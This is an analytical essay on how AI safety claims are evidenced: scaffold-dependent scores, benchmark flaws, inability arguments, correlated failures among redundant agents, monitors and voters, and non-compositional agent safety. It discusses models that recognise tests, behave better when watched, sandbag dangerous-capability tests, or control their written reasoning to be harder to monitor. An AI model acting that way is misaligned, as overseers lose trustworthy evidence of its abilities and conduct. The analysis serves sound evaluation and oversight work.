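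The index is too uncertain to show on its own whether progress has doubled. METR also relied on interviews and internal data, much of which isn't public. The index is better evidence that progress has sped up at all, since even the lowest of these estimates is above 1.

### Scores that depend on the scaffold

Suppose a model solves every puzzle in a reasoning test with a scaffold its developer adapted to it, but only 70% of them with the test's standard scaffold.

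The standard setup is useful for comparing models under the same conditions, and the adapted one is better evidence of what the model can do with suitable help, but neither score is simply the model's true ability. The higher score matters more for a claim that a model *can't* do something dangerous, because an attacker can build a better scaffold. For a claim about a particular product, the developer should test the setup its customers will use.

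Smaller changes to a test can also affect comparisons between models. Anthropic updated its version of the virology test that includes images so that newer models could use their thinking and effort settings. Claude Opus 5 scored higher than Claude Mythos 5 on the old version (0.59 to 0.56), but lower on the new one (0.55 to 0.59). Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful, which seems right for gaps of three or four points. But if the threshold had been 0.57, each model would have been above it on one version and below it on the other.

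The software around a model can also make it safer. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but safety instructions on Anthropic's own website improved its handling of such requests. A company that uses the model without those instructions can't assume it will get the improved result.

### Models that recognize tests

Unlike a transistor, a language model may behave differently during a test if it notices clues such as an implausible company name or a file that looks planted. It might behave better than it would in real use. It might also deliberately do badly on a test of a dangerous capability, which researchers call sandbagging.

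Suppose a developer runs 1,000 realistic scenarios and sees no violations. If the scenarios are representative and independent, the developer can be 95% confident that the violation rate is below about 3/1,000, or 0.3%. Now suppose the model recognized 900 of them as tests and would have behaved well in those however it usually behaves. Only the other 100 are informative, and they support an upper bound of about 3%. If the model recognized all 1,000, the result puts no upper bound on the real violation rate.

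Running more tests of the same kind helps only if the model fails to recognize some of them. Testers can look for signs of recognition in the model's written reasoning, but the model may recognize a test without mentioning it there. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among its most capable models at controlling what appears in its reasoning, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Its monitoring found no sandbagging. In its August risk report, Anthropic raised the possibility that models recognize tests more often than it believes, and listed this as a limitation of its argument about misalignment.

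When a model recognizes that it is being tested, some evidence is affected more than other evidence. If it solves a difficult hacking task, it has the ability whether or not it recognized the test. But if it behaves well or performs poorly, it may be doing so because it knows it is being tested.

### Flawed benchmarks

In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) examined 26 popular benchmarks. They listed 57 ways a benchmark could mislead someone making a real decision, and 196 measures that could reduce those risks. Their scoring system, BenchRisk, covers whether a benchmark is comprehensive, understandable, consistent, correct and likely to stay useful over time. All 26 benchmarks had significant risks in at least one of these respects.

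The calculation multiplies a problem's severity by its likelihood, which starts at 1. For example, developers may be able to run a benchmark as often as they like and tune their models to it. McGregor and colleagues give this problem a severity of 0.8. The safety benchmark AILuminate restricts such runs, which cuts the likelihood by 70%, so the remaining risk is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. AILuminate receives 0.56 points for this reduction from 0.8 to 0.24. WinoGrande, a benchmark without the restriction, receives none.

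BenchRisk shares some of the handbook's weaknesses. Its numbers come from expert judgment. If two measures each halve the likelihood of a problem, BenchRisk multiplies the effects and cuts the likelihood to a quarter, even if both measures work against the same cheaters. When five reviewers scored the same benchmark, they all agreed on 117 of the 196 measures. The list of problems is probably more useful than the exact scores. A poor score means only that users are more likely to draw a wrong conclusion.

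Anthropic doubts some of the tests in its system card. It plans to drop the DNA-screening test because a high score may not mean a design would work in a laboratory. On a test of running political influence campaigns, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range associated with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and the targets were simulated people.

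### The inability argument

Evidence about one component can sometimes rule out a harm from the whole system. Suppose every way of causing a certain disaster with a model's help requires the model to perform one difficult step, and it can't perform that step. Then the model can't help cause the disaster, however well it writes, plans or searches. AISI's early safety case template for cyberattack used this type of argument.

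The mathematics is simple. If the harm can't happen unless the step happens, then

$$P(\text{harm})\le P(\text{step})$$

If a harm requires a step that has zero probability, the harm has zero probability too. This holds whether or not components fail independently, and however the other capabilities interact, which are big advantages over adding failure rates or averaging test scores. The argument can also use different steps for different routes to the harm, as long as every route includes a step with zero probability.

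It depends on four premises: the developer has listed all the routes, the step is necessary for each one, the tests have drawn out the model's full ability, and nobody else can supply the step. Allowing for failures of these premises gives a more realistic bound:

$$P(\text{harm})\le P(\text{model does step})+P(\text{outsider does step})+P(\text{route avoids step})$$

Here "harm" means harm to which the model contributes. If the three probabilities are 0.1%, 2% and 3%, the bound is 5.1%. Better capability tests could reduce the first figure to zero, but the bound would still be 5%.

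More capability tests also can't show that the list of routes is complete. For example, a list that treats each domain separately could miss routes that combine capabilities from several domains. In its argument about misalignment, Anthropic's risk report makes "Threat modeling is sufficient" a separate claim from those about what the models can do, which is sensible because that claim needs its own evidence.

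It is often unclear whether a step is necessary. CB-2 is based on the scarce expertise that is "currently the primary barrier" to developing new weapons, but there may be a way around even the main barrier. In one exercise, Anthropic and the consultancy Frontier Design Group gave five teams 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Each team paired a biologist with an AI specialist. The two teams that included plant disease specialists scored slightly higher overall, but graders couldn't reliably distinguish their work from that of the generalists, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure.

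Either the model had supplied most of the missing expertise or the task hadn't required much of it. The scores can't distinguish between these explanations because every team used the model. Seven of the nine participants who gave ratings thought the task was impossible without the model, which suggests the first explanation. But five teams are too few to be sure, and protecting a crop is a different task from making a weapon.

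In its evaluation of Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Anthropic nevertheless determined in November that its acceleration threshold had been met. A model that can't do all of the research itself can still help people speed it up a great deal, so evidence against full automation doesn't rule out dangerous acceleration.

The third premise, full ability, is hard to establish because a model may fail a test only because the testers didn't find the right method. Two chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1 as comparable to a knowledgeable expert, but a third gave it zero. Anthropic's science fellows found that they needed their subject knowledge to ask questions that got useful answers. Attackers may be less skilled than these testers, but they may have more time, and someone could build a better scaffold after the release.

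A team might hire an expert, or use another company's model, for the one step that the first model can't do. This is the easiest of these problems to overlook. Experts who guided Mythos 5.1 rated the resulting weapons scenarios as largely feasible, whereas the plans that the fellows produced with it were only marginally feasible. The comparison is rough because the two groups didn't necessarily work on the same problems, but it suggests that a knowledgeable person can fill some of the gaps that an inability argument would depend on.

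The argument is strongest when a model fails a necessary step by a wide margin, even with expert help and good tools. Anthropic's case on CB-2 is weaker because it relies on general shortcomings, such as poor judgment and few new ideas, and doesn't identify a step that the model consistently fails.

Anthropic no longer relies on its models being unable to help with known weapons. Its claim that the risk is low now depends on safeguards, which have to be in place wherever the model could do harm. The Next Web reported that 133 million contractor chats ran without the bioweapon filters, which shows that someone has to check where the filters are switched on as well as test whether they work.

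## When may component reliabilities be multiplied?

A developer who relies on safeguards needs to know how often several of them fail at once. The quickest way to estimate this is to multiply their separate failure rates. Teams do the same for AI agents when one agent does the work and another checks it. This is valid only if the components, here usually individual agents in a group, fail independently. If their failures are related, the estimate can be too optimistic or too pessimistic, depending on how the system uses its components.

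### The product rule

Suppose that a system needs all four of its components, and that each succeeds on 75% of tasks. Out of 10,000 tasks, the first component succeeds on 7,500. If the second succeeds on 75% of those, 5,625 are left, and after the fourth component about 3,164, or 32%. In general, if component *i* succeeds with probability *p*<sub>i</sub>,

$$P(\text{all work})=p_1\times p_2\times\cdots\times p_m$$

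This is the series system again, the same reasoning that lets engineers add up handbook failure rates.

Now suppose that one success is enough, as when four monitors look for the same attack. The system fails only if all of them fail:

$$P(\text{at least one works})=1-(1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_m)$$

With the same four components, the system succeeds on 1 − 0.25<sup>4</sup> ≈ 99.6% of tasks.

### What independence means

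The first calculation assumed that the second component succeeds on 75% of *the tasks that the first one got right*. A separate test of the second component gives its success rate on all tasks, which may be different. For two components A and B,

$$P(\text{A and B work})=P(\text{A works})\times P(\text{B works}\mid\text{A works})$$

where the last term is the probability that B works given that A does. This equation is always true, so a developer may always multiply if each success rate comes from tasks on which the earlier components succeeded. Independence is the further assumption that B's success rate on those tasks is the same as its rate on all tasks. Only with that assumption can a developer multiply results from separate tests.

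Independence between every pair of components doesn't justify multiplying the reliabilities of three or more. Suppose two agents each succeed on half of tasks, independently, and a third succeeds when exactly one of the other two does and fails otherwise. Any two of these agents are independent, but all three never succeed on the same task, whereas multiplying their reliabilities gives 12.5%.

When one agent hands its work to another, the handoff can also go wrong. For this case, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, write the assumption as

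$$P(E_B\mid E_A\cap E_h)=P(E_B\mid E_h)$$

*E*<sub>A</sub> and *E*<sub>B</sub> mean that agents A and B followed their rules, and *E*<sub>h</sub> means that the handoff was valid. The agents' reliabilities may be multiplied only if, once we know the handoff was valid, learning that A followed its rules does not change our estimate of the probability that B followed its own.

Independence can fail even if the agents never communicate, because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose two agents each fail 40% of hard tasks and 2.5% of easy ones, and 20% of tasks are hard. Each agent fails 10% of the time overall. On any particular task, one agent's luck has no effect on the other's, but they still both fail on

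$$0.2\times0.4^2+0.8\times0.025^2=3.25\%$$

of tasks, more than three times the 1% that the product rule predicts. Eckhardt and Lee made this kind of argument about separately written programs in 1985.

### Bounds that need no assumption

Without any information about how failures are related, the success rates still limit what is possible:

$$\max\left(0,\ \sum_i p_i-(m-1)\right)\le P(\text{all work})\le\min_i p_i$$

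The lower bound applies when components never fail on the same task, so their failure rates add up. If four components each fail on a different quarter of the tasks, there is no task on which all four succeed. The upper bound applies when components fail together as much as possible. If all four fail on the same quarter, the system succeeds on the other 75%. The product rule's 32% is therefore one possibility in a range from 0 to 75%. If only one component has to succeed, the range is 75% to 100%.

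The bounds are more useful for very reliable components. If a system needs four components that each work 99% of the time, it works between 96% and 99% of the time, and the product rule gives 96.06%. A developer can add up the four failure rates to get an upper bound on the system's failure rate without assuming independence.

The individual failure rates of redundant components don't determine how often they all fail together. If each of four monitors misses 1% of attacks, the share missed by all four could be anywhere from zero to 1%. It would be one in a hundred million if their misses were independent. Nearly all of the claimed benefit of a figure that low comes from assuming independence, so a developer who claims it needs evidence about joint failures.

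### Two copies of one model

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the assumption on 18,000 missions, each carried out by two agents in a chain. The missions were retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit, and fixed code decided whether each agent followed its rules. The first agent always ran Mistral Small 24B. The second ran the same model, a different model from the same vendor (Ministral 8B), or a model from another vendor (Gemma 3 12B), with 6,000 missions for each. The researchers registered their hypotheses, sample sizes and main analysis before they had any results, but only in their own code repository.

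| | Same model | Different model, same vendor | Different model and vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents failed | 2,177 | 2,289 | 1,987 |
| Only the first failed | 189 | 66 | 289 |
| Only the second failed | 52 | 757 | 225 |
| Neither failed | 3,582 | 2,888 | 3,499 |
| Overlap (both failed, as a share of missions where either did) | 90.0% | 73.6% | 79.4% |
| Odds ratio | about 780 | about 130 | about 110 |

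When both agents were copies of one model, the first failed 39.4% of missions and the second failed 37.2%. If their failures were independent, both would have failed 14.6% of missions, but both failed 36.3%. The second agent succeeded on 98.6% of the missions where the first succeeded and on 8% of those where it failed.

Using a different model reduced the association between the agents' failures, but using a different vendor brought no clear further gain. Failures overlapped more with the other vendor's model than with Ministral 8B, the different model from the same vendor, but that comparison is misleading. Ministral 8B is a weaker model that failed about half its missions, often alone, which lowered its overlap. The odds ratio is less sensitive to such differences in failure rates. It compares the odds that the second agent fails after the first has failed with the odds after the first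 has succeeded. On that measure, the difference between the two vendors could easily be chance. Bhardwaj and colleagues report that their prediction of a further benefit from a different vendor failed. They chose to emphasize the odds ratio after seeing the data, but their registered measure also showed less association with the other vendor's model than with two copies of one model.

In a chain, the second agent may fail because the first gave it bad input. To check for this, Bhardwaj and colleagues ran two other arrangements in which the agents never saw each other's work. Two copies of one model again failed together more often than two different models did. In one arrangement, where three agents voted, the overlap in failures for two copies of one model was about 83%. Two of the three agents in that arrangement ran the same model throughout, while the third agent's model varied. The association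 between those two agents' failures didn't change significantly in any of 15 comparisons, which makes it less likely that something other than the change of model produced the results.

The experiment has several limits. Changing the model also changed the second agent's ability. The main test used mid-sized models, only one alternative from each type of vendor, and two kinds of business task. The three authors are independent researchers testing their own framework, and Varun Pratap Bhardwaj is affiliated with Qualixar, which develops the accompanying software. The registered hypotheses, automatic scoring, published scripts and report of a failed prediction reduce the concern about bias.

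The results are strong evidence that these agents do not fail independently, but the 90% figure may not apply to others. In a smaller test, the first agent, Grok 4.5, failed only 33 of 1,901 missions. The second agent failed all 33 of those missions, but it also failed 80 others, so the overlap was only 29% (33 of the 113 missions that at least one agent failed).

### How much a second agent adds

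Suppose that two agents each fail on 10% of tasks and that their failures overlap by 90%, as in the experiment. If *x* is the share of tasks on which both fail, then at least one fails on 0.1 + 0.1 − *x*, so

$$\frac{x}{0.2-x}=0.9,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad x\approx0.095$$

If the second agent is a backup or a checker, the pair fails on about 9.5% of tasks, rather than the 1% predicted by the product rule. The checker catches only about one in twenty of the first agent's failures. The result is similar if we carry over the experiment's odds ratio of 780 instead of the overlap, with the pair failing on 9.0% of tasks.

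Now suppose the agents form a chain in which both must succeed. At least one fails on 0.2 − 0.095 = 10.5% of tasks, so the chain succeeds on about 89%. The product rule gives 81%, which is too pessimistic.

The same quantity causes both errors. For two components,

$$P(\text{both work})=p_1p_2+c$$

$$P(\text{both fail})=(1-p_1)(1-p_2)+c$$

where *c* is the covariance, which is positive if the components tend to fail together. Here it is about 0.085. It makes success more likely for a chain and failure more likely for a pair of alternatives.

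Bhardwaj and colleagues advise against multiplying the reliabilities of agents that share a model. This is sensible for checkers and backups, but in the chain they tested, the product rule underestimated the success rate, predicting 38% when the real rate was 60%. The rule is too optimistic about a chain only if the components tend to fail on different tasks. For two components that each work 90% of the time, this can lower the success rate from the predicted 81% to 80% at most.

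### Do different designs fail separately?

Software engineers have tried to make failures independent by having separate teams write versions of the same program and taking a vote among their outputs. In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested 27 such programs, written by students at two universities, on a million inputs. The programs failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

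*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents in three programming languages. Each program used a set of radar points to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. At least two programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many made the same geometry mistake, drawing the circle that passes through three points when the task required the smallest circle that contains them.

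Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. However, one bad program caused more than half of all the failures, and any two better programs could outvote it. The worst groups still failed 419 times, because two programs with the same mistake can also outvote a correct one.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models, some now fairly old, on 224 programming problems. Letting five programs vote raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain expected if their failures were independent. With five programs from one model, the figure was 24%. Failures were more closely related on extreme inputs, such as those of the maximum permitted size, which is a problem for anyone who wants redundancy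 mainly for unusual situations.

A panel of AI judges has the same problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* reports an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine judges. A standard formula gives the number of independent votes that would be about as informative:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}=\frac{9}{1+8\times0.391}\approx2.2$$

Here *k* is the number of judges and φ̄ is the average correlation. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) also found that all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, 5.1% of the total. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item.

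Researchers disagree about whether better models will fail more independently. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures were more distinct from those of other models, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models' errors were more correlated. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so both could be right. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) argues that the number of agents, vendors or model families is a poor predictor of whether agents will fail together. Developers therefore need to measure joint failures for the agents and tasks they use.

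### Common causes

A simple way to include common-cause failures in a calculation is the beta-factor model, which divides each component's failures into a shared part and an independent part. Suppose that each component fails with probability *q* and that a fraction γ of this comes from a shared cause. For two components,

$$P(\text{both fail})=\gamma q+(1-\gamma q)\left(\frac{q-\gamma q}{1-\gamma q}\right)^2$$

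If *q* is 1% and γ is 10%, the probability that both components fail is about 0.11%, eleven times what it would be if they failed independently. Adding a third component lowers the probability that all fail only to 0.10%, and adding more can't lower it further, because the shared cause disables them all. γ would have to be about 95% to reproduce the example of two agents whose failures overlap by 90%.

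*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) points out that even different models can fail together if they rely on the same corrupted search index, measurements or tools. For example, three different models may all approve a wrong answer from the maintenance assistant if they check it against the same outdated procedure.

Even a small shared part can overwhelm the benefit of voting. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) claims that 11 agents with a 5% error rate can reach 3.4 failures per million by voting, even if the correlation between their errors is as high as about 0.99. Its formula for the failure rate with correlation ρ is

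$$P_{\text{sys}}=\rho p+(1-\rho)P_{\text{ind}}$$

where *p* is one agent's error rate and *P*<sub>ind</sub> the failure rate of the vote under independence. With a correlation of only 0.1, this gives about 0.5%, or 5,000 failures per million. The mistake is in the algebra. The expression that supposedly gives the highest tolerable correlation actually gives 1 − ρ, the share of cases that would have to be independent.

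### The voter can fail too

Someone or something has to combine the agents' answers. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, include this step in the calculation. If the voter fails with probability θ<sub>V</sub>, and too many agents fail with probability Φ, the system fails with probability

$$\theta_{\text{sys}}=\theta_V+(1-\theta_V)\Phi$$

If the voter fails on 5% of tasks, the system does too, even with a thousand perfect agents.

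Tunctürk and colleagues tested a system that reads pages from the European Chemicals Agency and lists the hazard statements for a substance. On substances with more than one statement, the best model made no errors in 70 runs, the middle one failed 7 of 69 and the weakest failed 30 of 70. A majority vote of the three failed once in 70. The researchers estimated from the agents' separate results that the whole system would fail on 3.6% to 6.2% of tasks with a nearly perfect voter, compared with 0.05% to 3.6% for the best model alone and 8.2% to 12.6% for the middle one. A voter that failed 5% of the time would raise the system's range to 8.3% to 10.8%, removing most of its advantage over the middle model.

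Only one vote failed. A server error had removed one model's answer, so the two remaining models had to agree, and one of them omitted a statement. Testing each agent separately would not have exposed this weakness in how the system combined their answers.

Allowing for shared causes changed these estimates surprisingly little, partly because the calculation limits the shared part to the failure rate of the best model, which was close to zero. It can't represent a cause that affects only the two weaker models, even though those two can outvote the best one. For substances with several statements, both weaker models would fail on about 4% of runs if their failures were independent, but the figure could be as high as 10%. They never failed on the same run in the test, but it covered only nine substances, each submitted ten times, so this is weak evidence either way.

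### Using measurements of joint success

Bhardwaj and colleagues propose to measure how often small groups of components succeed together, then calculate the worst result for the whole system that fits those measurements. Suppose that each of three components succeeds on 60% of tasks, and that any two of them both succeed on 46.5%. Within the 60% of tasks on which A succeeds, B succeeds on 46.5 percentage points and C on 46.5. These must overlap by at least

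$$46.5+46.5-60=33$$

points, so all three succeed on at least 33% of tasks. They can't all succeed more often than two of them do, so the maximum is 46.5%. The product rule gives 21.6%, which the measurements rule out.

For more components, linear programming can find the limits by calculating the highest or lowest value a quantity can have under a set of constraints. Four components, for example, have 16 possible patterns of success and failure. The program finds the probabilities of these patterns that make complete success as rare as possible without contradicting the measurements. It allows for chance by using a confidence interval around each measured rate.

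Bhardwaj and colleagues applied this to four copies of one model on 717 missions. Using the success rates of single agents and pairs, they could guarantee with 95% confidence that all four agents succeed on at least 24.55% of such missions. Adding the success rates for groups of three raised this lower bound to 41.16%. All four agents had succeeded on 53.3% of the missions.

All four agents had run on the same missions, so it was easier here to count the missions on which all four succeeded. That count gives a 95% lower bound of about 50%. Bhardwaj and colleagues also prefer the count when a team has run the whole system. Their linear program is useful when a team has tested groups of components together but hasn't yet run them all together. It can handle about eight components but not fifty, because the number of patterns doubles with each added component. The floor applies only to the tested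 models, arrangement and mix of tasks.

The floor applies to systems that need every component to succeed. In these systems, the product rule is too cautious when components fail together. For a set of backups, a developer would need to find the highest possible probability that all of them fail, which the same type of program can do.

### Why more data can't fix the wrong model

Engineers could instead fit a statistical model of how failures are related. One common choice is the one-factor Gaussian copula, which assumes that a single hidden factor makes all the components more or less likely to succeed together. For the three components in the last example, this model predicts that all three succeed on 39.2% of tasks. But the true figure could be 33.0% even if the model exactly matches the success rate of each component and each pair.

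Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated this case. From each set of simulated data, they calculated a lower bound that should have been below the true success rate 95% of the time. It was below the true rate only 36% of the time with 250 tasks and 1% of the time with 2,000 tasks. When the model was correct, the bound was below the true rate 94% to 96% of the time.

More data made the bound worse because it reduced only the random error. With a small sample, the margin for chance is wide, so the bound sometimes falls below the true rate by luck. Four times as much data halves that margin, but the model's estimate is still 6.2 percentage points too high, so the bound settles just below 39.2% when the true rate is 33.0%. Detecting this error requires counting how often all three components succeed together, because data on single components and pairs can't reveal it.

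Bhardwaj and colleagues constructed this example to be as bad as possible, but something similar can happen with real models. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 language models. All 67 failed the same 17 problems (5.2%), while a Gaussian model fitted to their pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The 95% confidence interval for the observed rate is 3.0% to 8.1%, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap. Some of the gap could come from mistakes in the answer key, which would make all 67 models look wrong.

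The share of problems that every model gets wrong also limits how accurate voting can be. If every model is wrong on the same 5.2% of problems, no method of choosing among their answers can be right on more than 94.8%.

### Testing the whole system as it runs

A team can avoid the question of how components are related by recording whether the whole system succeeds. But if the team keeps checking the results and stops as soon as they are good enough, an ordinary confidence interval is no longer valid. Bhardwaj and colleagues use a running score that accounts for this repeated checking and early stopping.

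Suppose the team wants to show that its system succeeds more than 80% of the time. The score starts at 1. In one version, each success multiplies it by 1.125 and each failure by 0.5. For a system that succeeds exactly 80% of the time, the average multiplier is

$$0.8\times1.125+0.2\times0.5=1$$

so the score has no tendency to grow. The team can make its claim once the score reaches 20, which would take 26 successes in a row. The probability that a system with a success rate of 80% or less ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the team looks.

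This works however the components are related, but it requires that a system below the target never has more than an 80% chance of succeeding at the next task, whatever happened before. A run of unusually easy tasks could break that condition.

### Human and AI checks

People who argue for AI as a second pair of eyes sometimes multiply too. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues that an AI assistant which misses many laboratory hazards can still make a laboratory safer. If a researcher misses 20% of hazards and the assistant misses 30%, Radpour calculates that both miss

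$$0.2\times0.3=6\%$$

With an assistant that misses 40%, the figure is 8%.

The general argument is reasonable, because an AI assistant doesn't get tired during a night shift and so its mistakes may well differ from a person's. Radpour also cites a clinical study in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. That is better evidence than the multiplication, because the study measured doctors and AI working together.

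But the 6% assumes that the two miss hazards independently, which Radpour doesn't test. With the same two miss rates, both could miss anywhere from 0 to 20% of hazards. Some hazards may be hard for both to notice, such as static electricity that builds up without visible signs.

Radpour acknowledges that people may rely on the assistant too much, and that this would make their errors correlated with the assistant's. It could also raise the person's miss rate. Suppose the researcher becomes less careful and misses half of the hazards that the assistant doesn't mention. Even if the researcher acts on every warning, the two together miss 0.3 × 0.5 = 15%, only slightly better than the researcher alone. If the researcher stops looking and just waits for warnings, they miss 30%, which is worse than having no assistant. Testing the person and the assistant separately would not reveal this, because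 the person's miss rate changes when the assistant is there.

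## Can a system made of safe components be unsafe?

A system can cause harm even when none of its components fails. In that case, knowing how often the components fail together doesn't help. In this section, the components are first modules, such as a sensor or a program, and later whole AI agents.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson distinguishes component failure accidents, in which one or more parts break, from component interaction accidents, in which every part may meet its specification. Engineers usually treat breakages as random. An interaction accident comes from an error in the design, so it can happen again under the same circumstances.

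One of Leveson's examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost in December 1999. The probable sequence was as follows.

1. The lander had to shut off its engines when it reached the ground, so each of its three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect touchdown.
2. The legs unfolded during the descent, and the movement produced spurious signals. This noise was normal and expected.
3. The software engineers had instructions to treat such signals as a landing, and their program did so.
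4. The program shut off the engines about 130 feet above the ground, and the lander hit the surface at about 50 miles per hour, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Faults NASA's Mars Missions*.

Testing the legs alone would have shown that they unfolded and could detect the ground, and testing the program alone would have shown that it shut off the engines when it received a touchdown signal. To find the problem, somebody had to run the two together or work out what a signal from the legs could mean at each stage of the descent.

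Leveson presents this as the established cause, but the investigators were less certain. SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* reports that the review board found "compelling evidence" of an early engine shutdown but had no flight data to confirm it. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) examines the decision to omit telemetry during the descent. The board couldn't rule out other causes, including heatshield damage from a micrometeoroid, which would have been an ordinary component failure. The design error existed whether or not it caused the loss, and engineers corrected it for the next lander.

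### Safety as a control problem

In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), Leveson proposes that engineers treat safety as a control problem. They first decide which states the system must never enter and express these as constraints, such as "the engines must stay on until the lander is on the ground". Then they check whether anything enforces each constraint.

Controllers, which can be people or programs, do the enforcing. A controller chooses its actions using a process model, a record of the system's state that it updates from feedback. The lander's program had a sensible rule for shutting off the engines, but its process model recorded a landing that hadn't happened.

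Leveson still includes component failures as one cause of accidents among several, along with management. For the explosion at the Texas City oil refinery, which followed years of poor maintenance, Leveson lists broken alarms and sensors but also "diffusion of responsibility and authority". Leveson says most losses that involve software come from errors in the requirements.

Leveson defines risk by how well the controls can enforce the constraints, rather than by the probability and severity of failures. This helps a designer, who can look for a constraint that nothing enforces. It is less useful to a buyer or regulator with a numerical target, who cannot compare "strong controls" with a target of one accident in a million flights.

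In *Component Reliability and System Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2018) defends component analysis, pointing out that civil aviation became very safe by rigorously pursuing component reliability. Ladkin also thinks that Leveson's method can find causes where there aren't any. An early version led analysts of a German train derailment to count missing feedback between levels of the railway's hierarchy as a cause. The railway could have answered that it had run that way for 150 years with few such accidents.

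Ladkin develops a rival method, Why-Because Analysis, and had not seen Leveson's method produce a result that a careful analyst couldn't have reached with his. In an earlier message, *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761* (2014), Ladkin describes how Daniel Jackson applied a software modeling tool to an example from Leveson's book and found things that Leveson's method had missed.

These are good reasons to doubt that Leveson's method finds every dangerous interaction, or that no other method could, but they don't show that interactions are unimportant. The two sides are closer than their tone suggests. Ladkin accepts that most mission failures in carefully developed systems come from a mismatch between the requirements and the actual operating conditions. DNV, which favors the systems view, accepts that component methods can be adequate for simple systems and that reliable parts still matter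 in complex ones.

### Two safe agents that are unsafe together

Researchers found in 2024 that people could misuse a combination of models even if each model was safe on its own. *Safety is Non-Compositional* later proved a similar claim about agents.

It describes a system as a set of capabilities and a list of rules. Each rule says that whoever has certain capabilities can also obtain another. Suppose that one office agent can read customers' records and another can send email outside the company. The forbidden result is a leak of customers' data, and there is one rule:

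$$\{\text{read records},\ \text{send email}\}\rightarrow\text{leak}$$

The records agent can't leak anything because it can't send email, and the email agent can't because it has no records. Each would pass a test for leaks, but if they can work together, they have both capabilities needed for a leak. This example is essentially the whole proof, since one counterexample is enough to show that combining two safe agents doesn't always give a safe system.

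The general calculation is called a closure. Start with the set *A* of capabilities that the agents have. Add everything that a rule allows, then check the rules again, because the new capabilities may satisfy more of them:

$$C_0=A,\qquad C_{i+1}=C_i\cup\bigcup\{T:\ (S,T)\text{ is a rule and }S\subseteq C_i\}$$

A rule requires the capabilities in *S* and provides those in *T*. The calculation stops when a round adds nothing, and the final set is the closure, cl(*A*). The system is safe when cl(*A*) contains nothing from *F*, the set of forbidden results.

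*Safety is Non-Compositional* works through an example of booking a trip to Paris, with 12 capabilities and eight rules. The agents start with two capabilities, interpreting the traveler's request and looking up the traveler's profile.

| Round | What the agents have | What it lets them add |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Interpreted request | Flight search, hotel search, visa check |
| 2 | Profile, flight search and hotel search | Best price |
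| 3 | Best price and visa check | Flight booking |
| 3 | Best price | Hotel booking |
| 4 | Flight booking and hotel booking | Itinerary |
| 4 | Flight booking | Insurance |
| 4 | Hotel booking | Local activities |
| 5 | Flight booking, hotel booking and insurance | Package deal |

A sixth round adds nothing, so the closure contains all 12 capabilities.

Now suppose the company forbids its agents to book flights without a person's approval, and gives the two starting capabilities to different agents. The agent that interprets requests can search for flights and hotels and check visas, but it can do nothing more because finding the best price requires the profile. The agent with the profile can't do anything else. Each agent would pass a separate check, yet together they can book a flight in the third round.

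The theorem depends on rules that require two or more capabilities at once. If every rule required only one, any forbidden result would follow from a single starting capability. An agent with that capability could reach the result alone and would fail its own safety check, so a group of agents that each passed would always be safe.

Rules with several requirements, or joint dependencies, seem to be common. *Safety is Non-Compositional* examined 900 records of multi-tool tasks from two 2023 benchmarks and found joint dependencies in 42.6% of them (95% confidence interval 39.4% to 45.8%). The rate was 47.4% in the first benchmark and 36.5% in the second. A program inferred the dependencies in the first benchmark, although two people who labeled a tenth of its records by hand agreed with each other fairly well. Planned checks on two further datasets were unfinished.

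This percentage measures how often tasks need several things at once, not how many groups of agents are dangerous. Most of these joint dependencies are harmless, such as an itinerary that requires both a flight and a hotel.

### How much the theorem rules out

Cosimo Spera, who wrote the paper, acknowledges that the mathematics isn't new. Logicians and computer scientists have long known that facts together can have consequences that none has alone, and security researchers have studied attackers who combine permissions for decades. Spera works for Minerva CQ, and according to the paper's first page, a provisional patent protects its methods. He therefore has a commercial interest in the conclusion that checking agents separately isn't enough.

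Some of the paper's other theorems are wrong. One is that each added capability brings diminishing returns. In the smallest example, adding email to an empty system adds one capability, but adding it to a system that can already read records adds two, email and the leak. Another is that it is computationally hard to decide whether a set of capabilities is a *minimal* unsafe set, meaning an unsafe set that becomes safe if any single capability is removed. An analyst can decide this quickly by running the closure once on the whole set and once with each capability left out. Neither mistake affects the main theorem.

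The main theorem shows that a group of agents can be unsafe even if each one passed its own check, so approving the group on that basis, a common shortcut, is unsound. Information about the components can still be enough to assess the system if the assessor keeps a list of each agent's capabilities, not just a verdict of "safe". The lists can be merged, and the closure of the merged list gives the right answer if the rules are complete.

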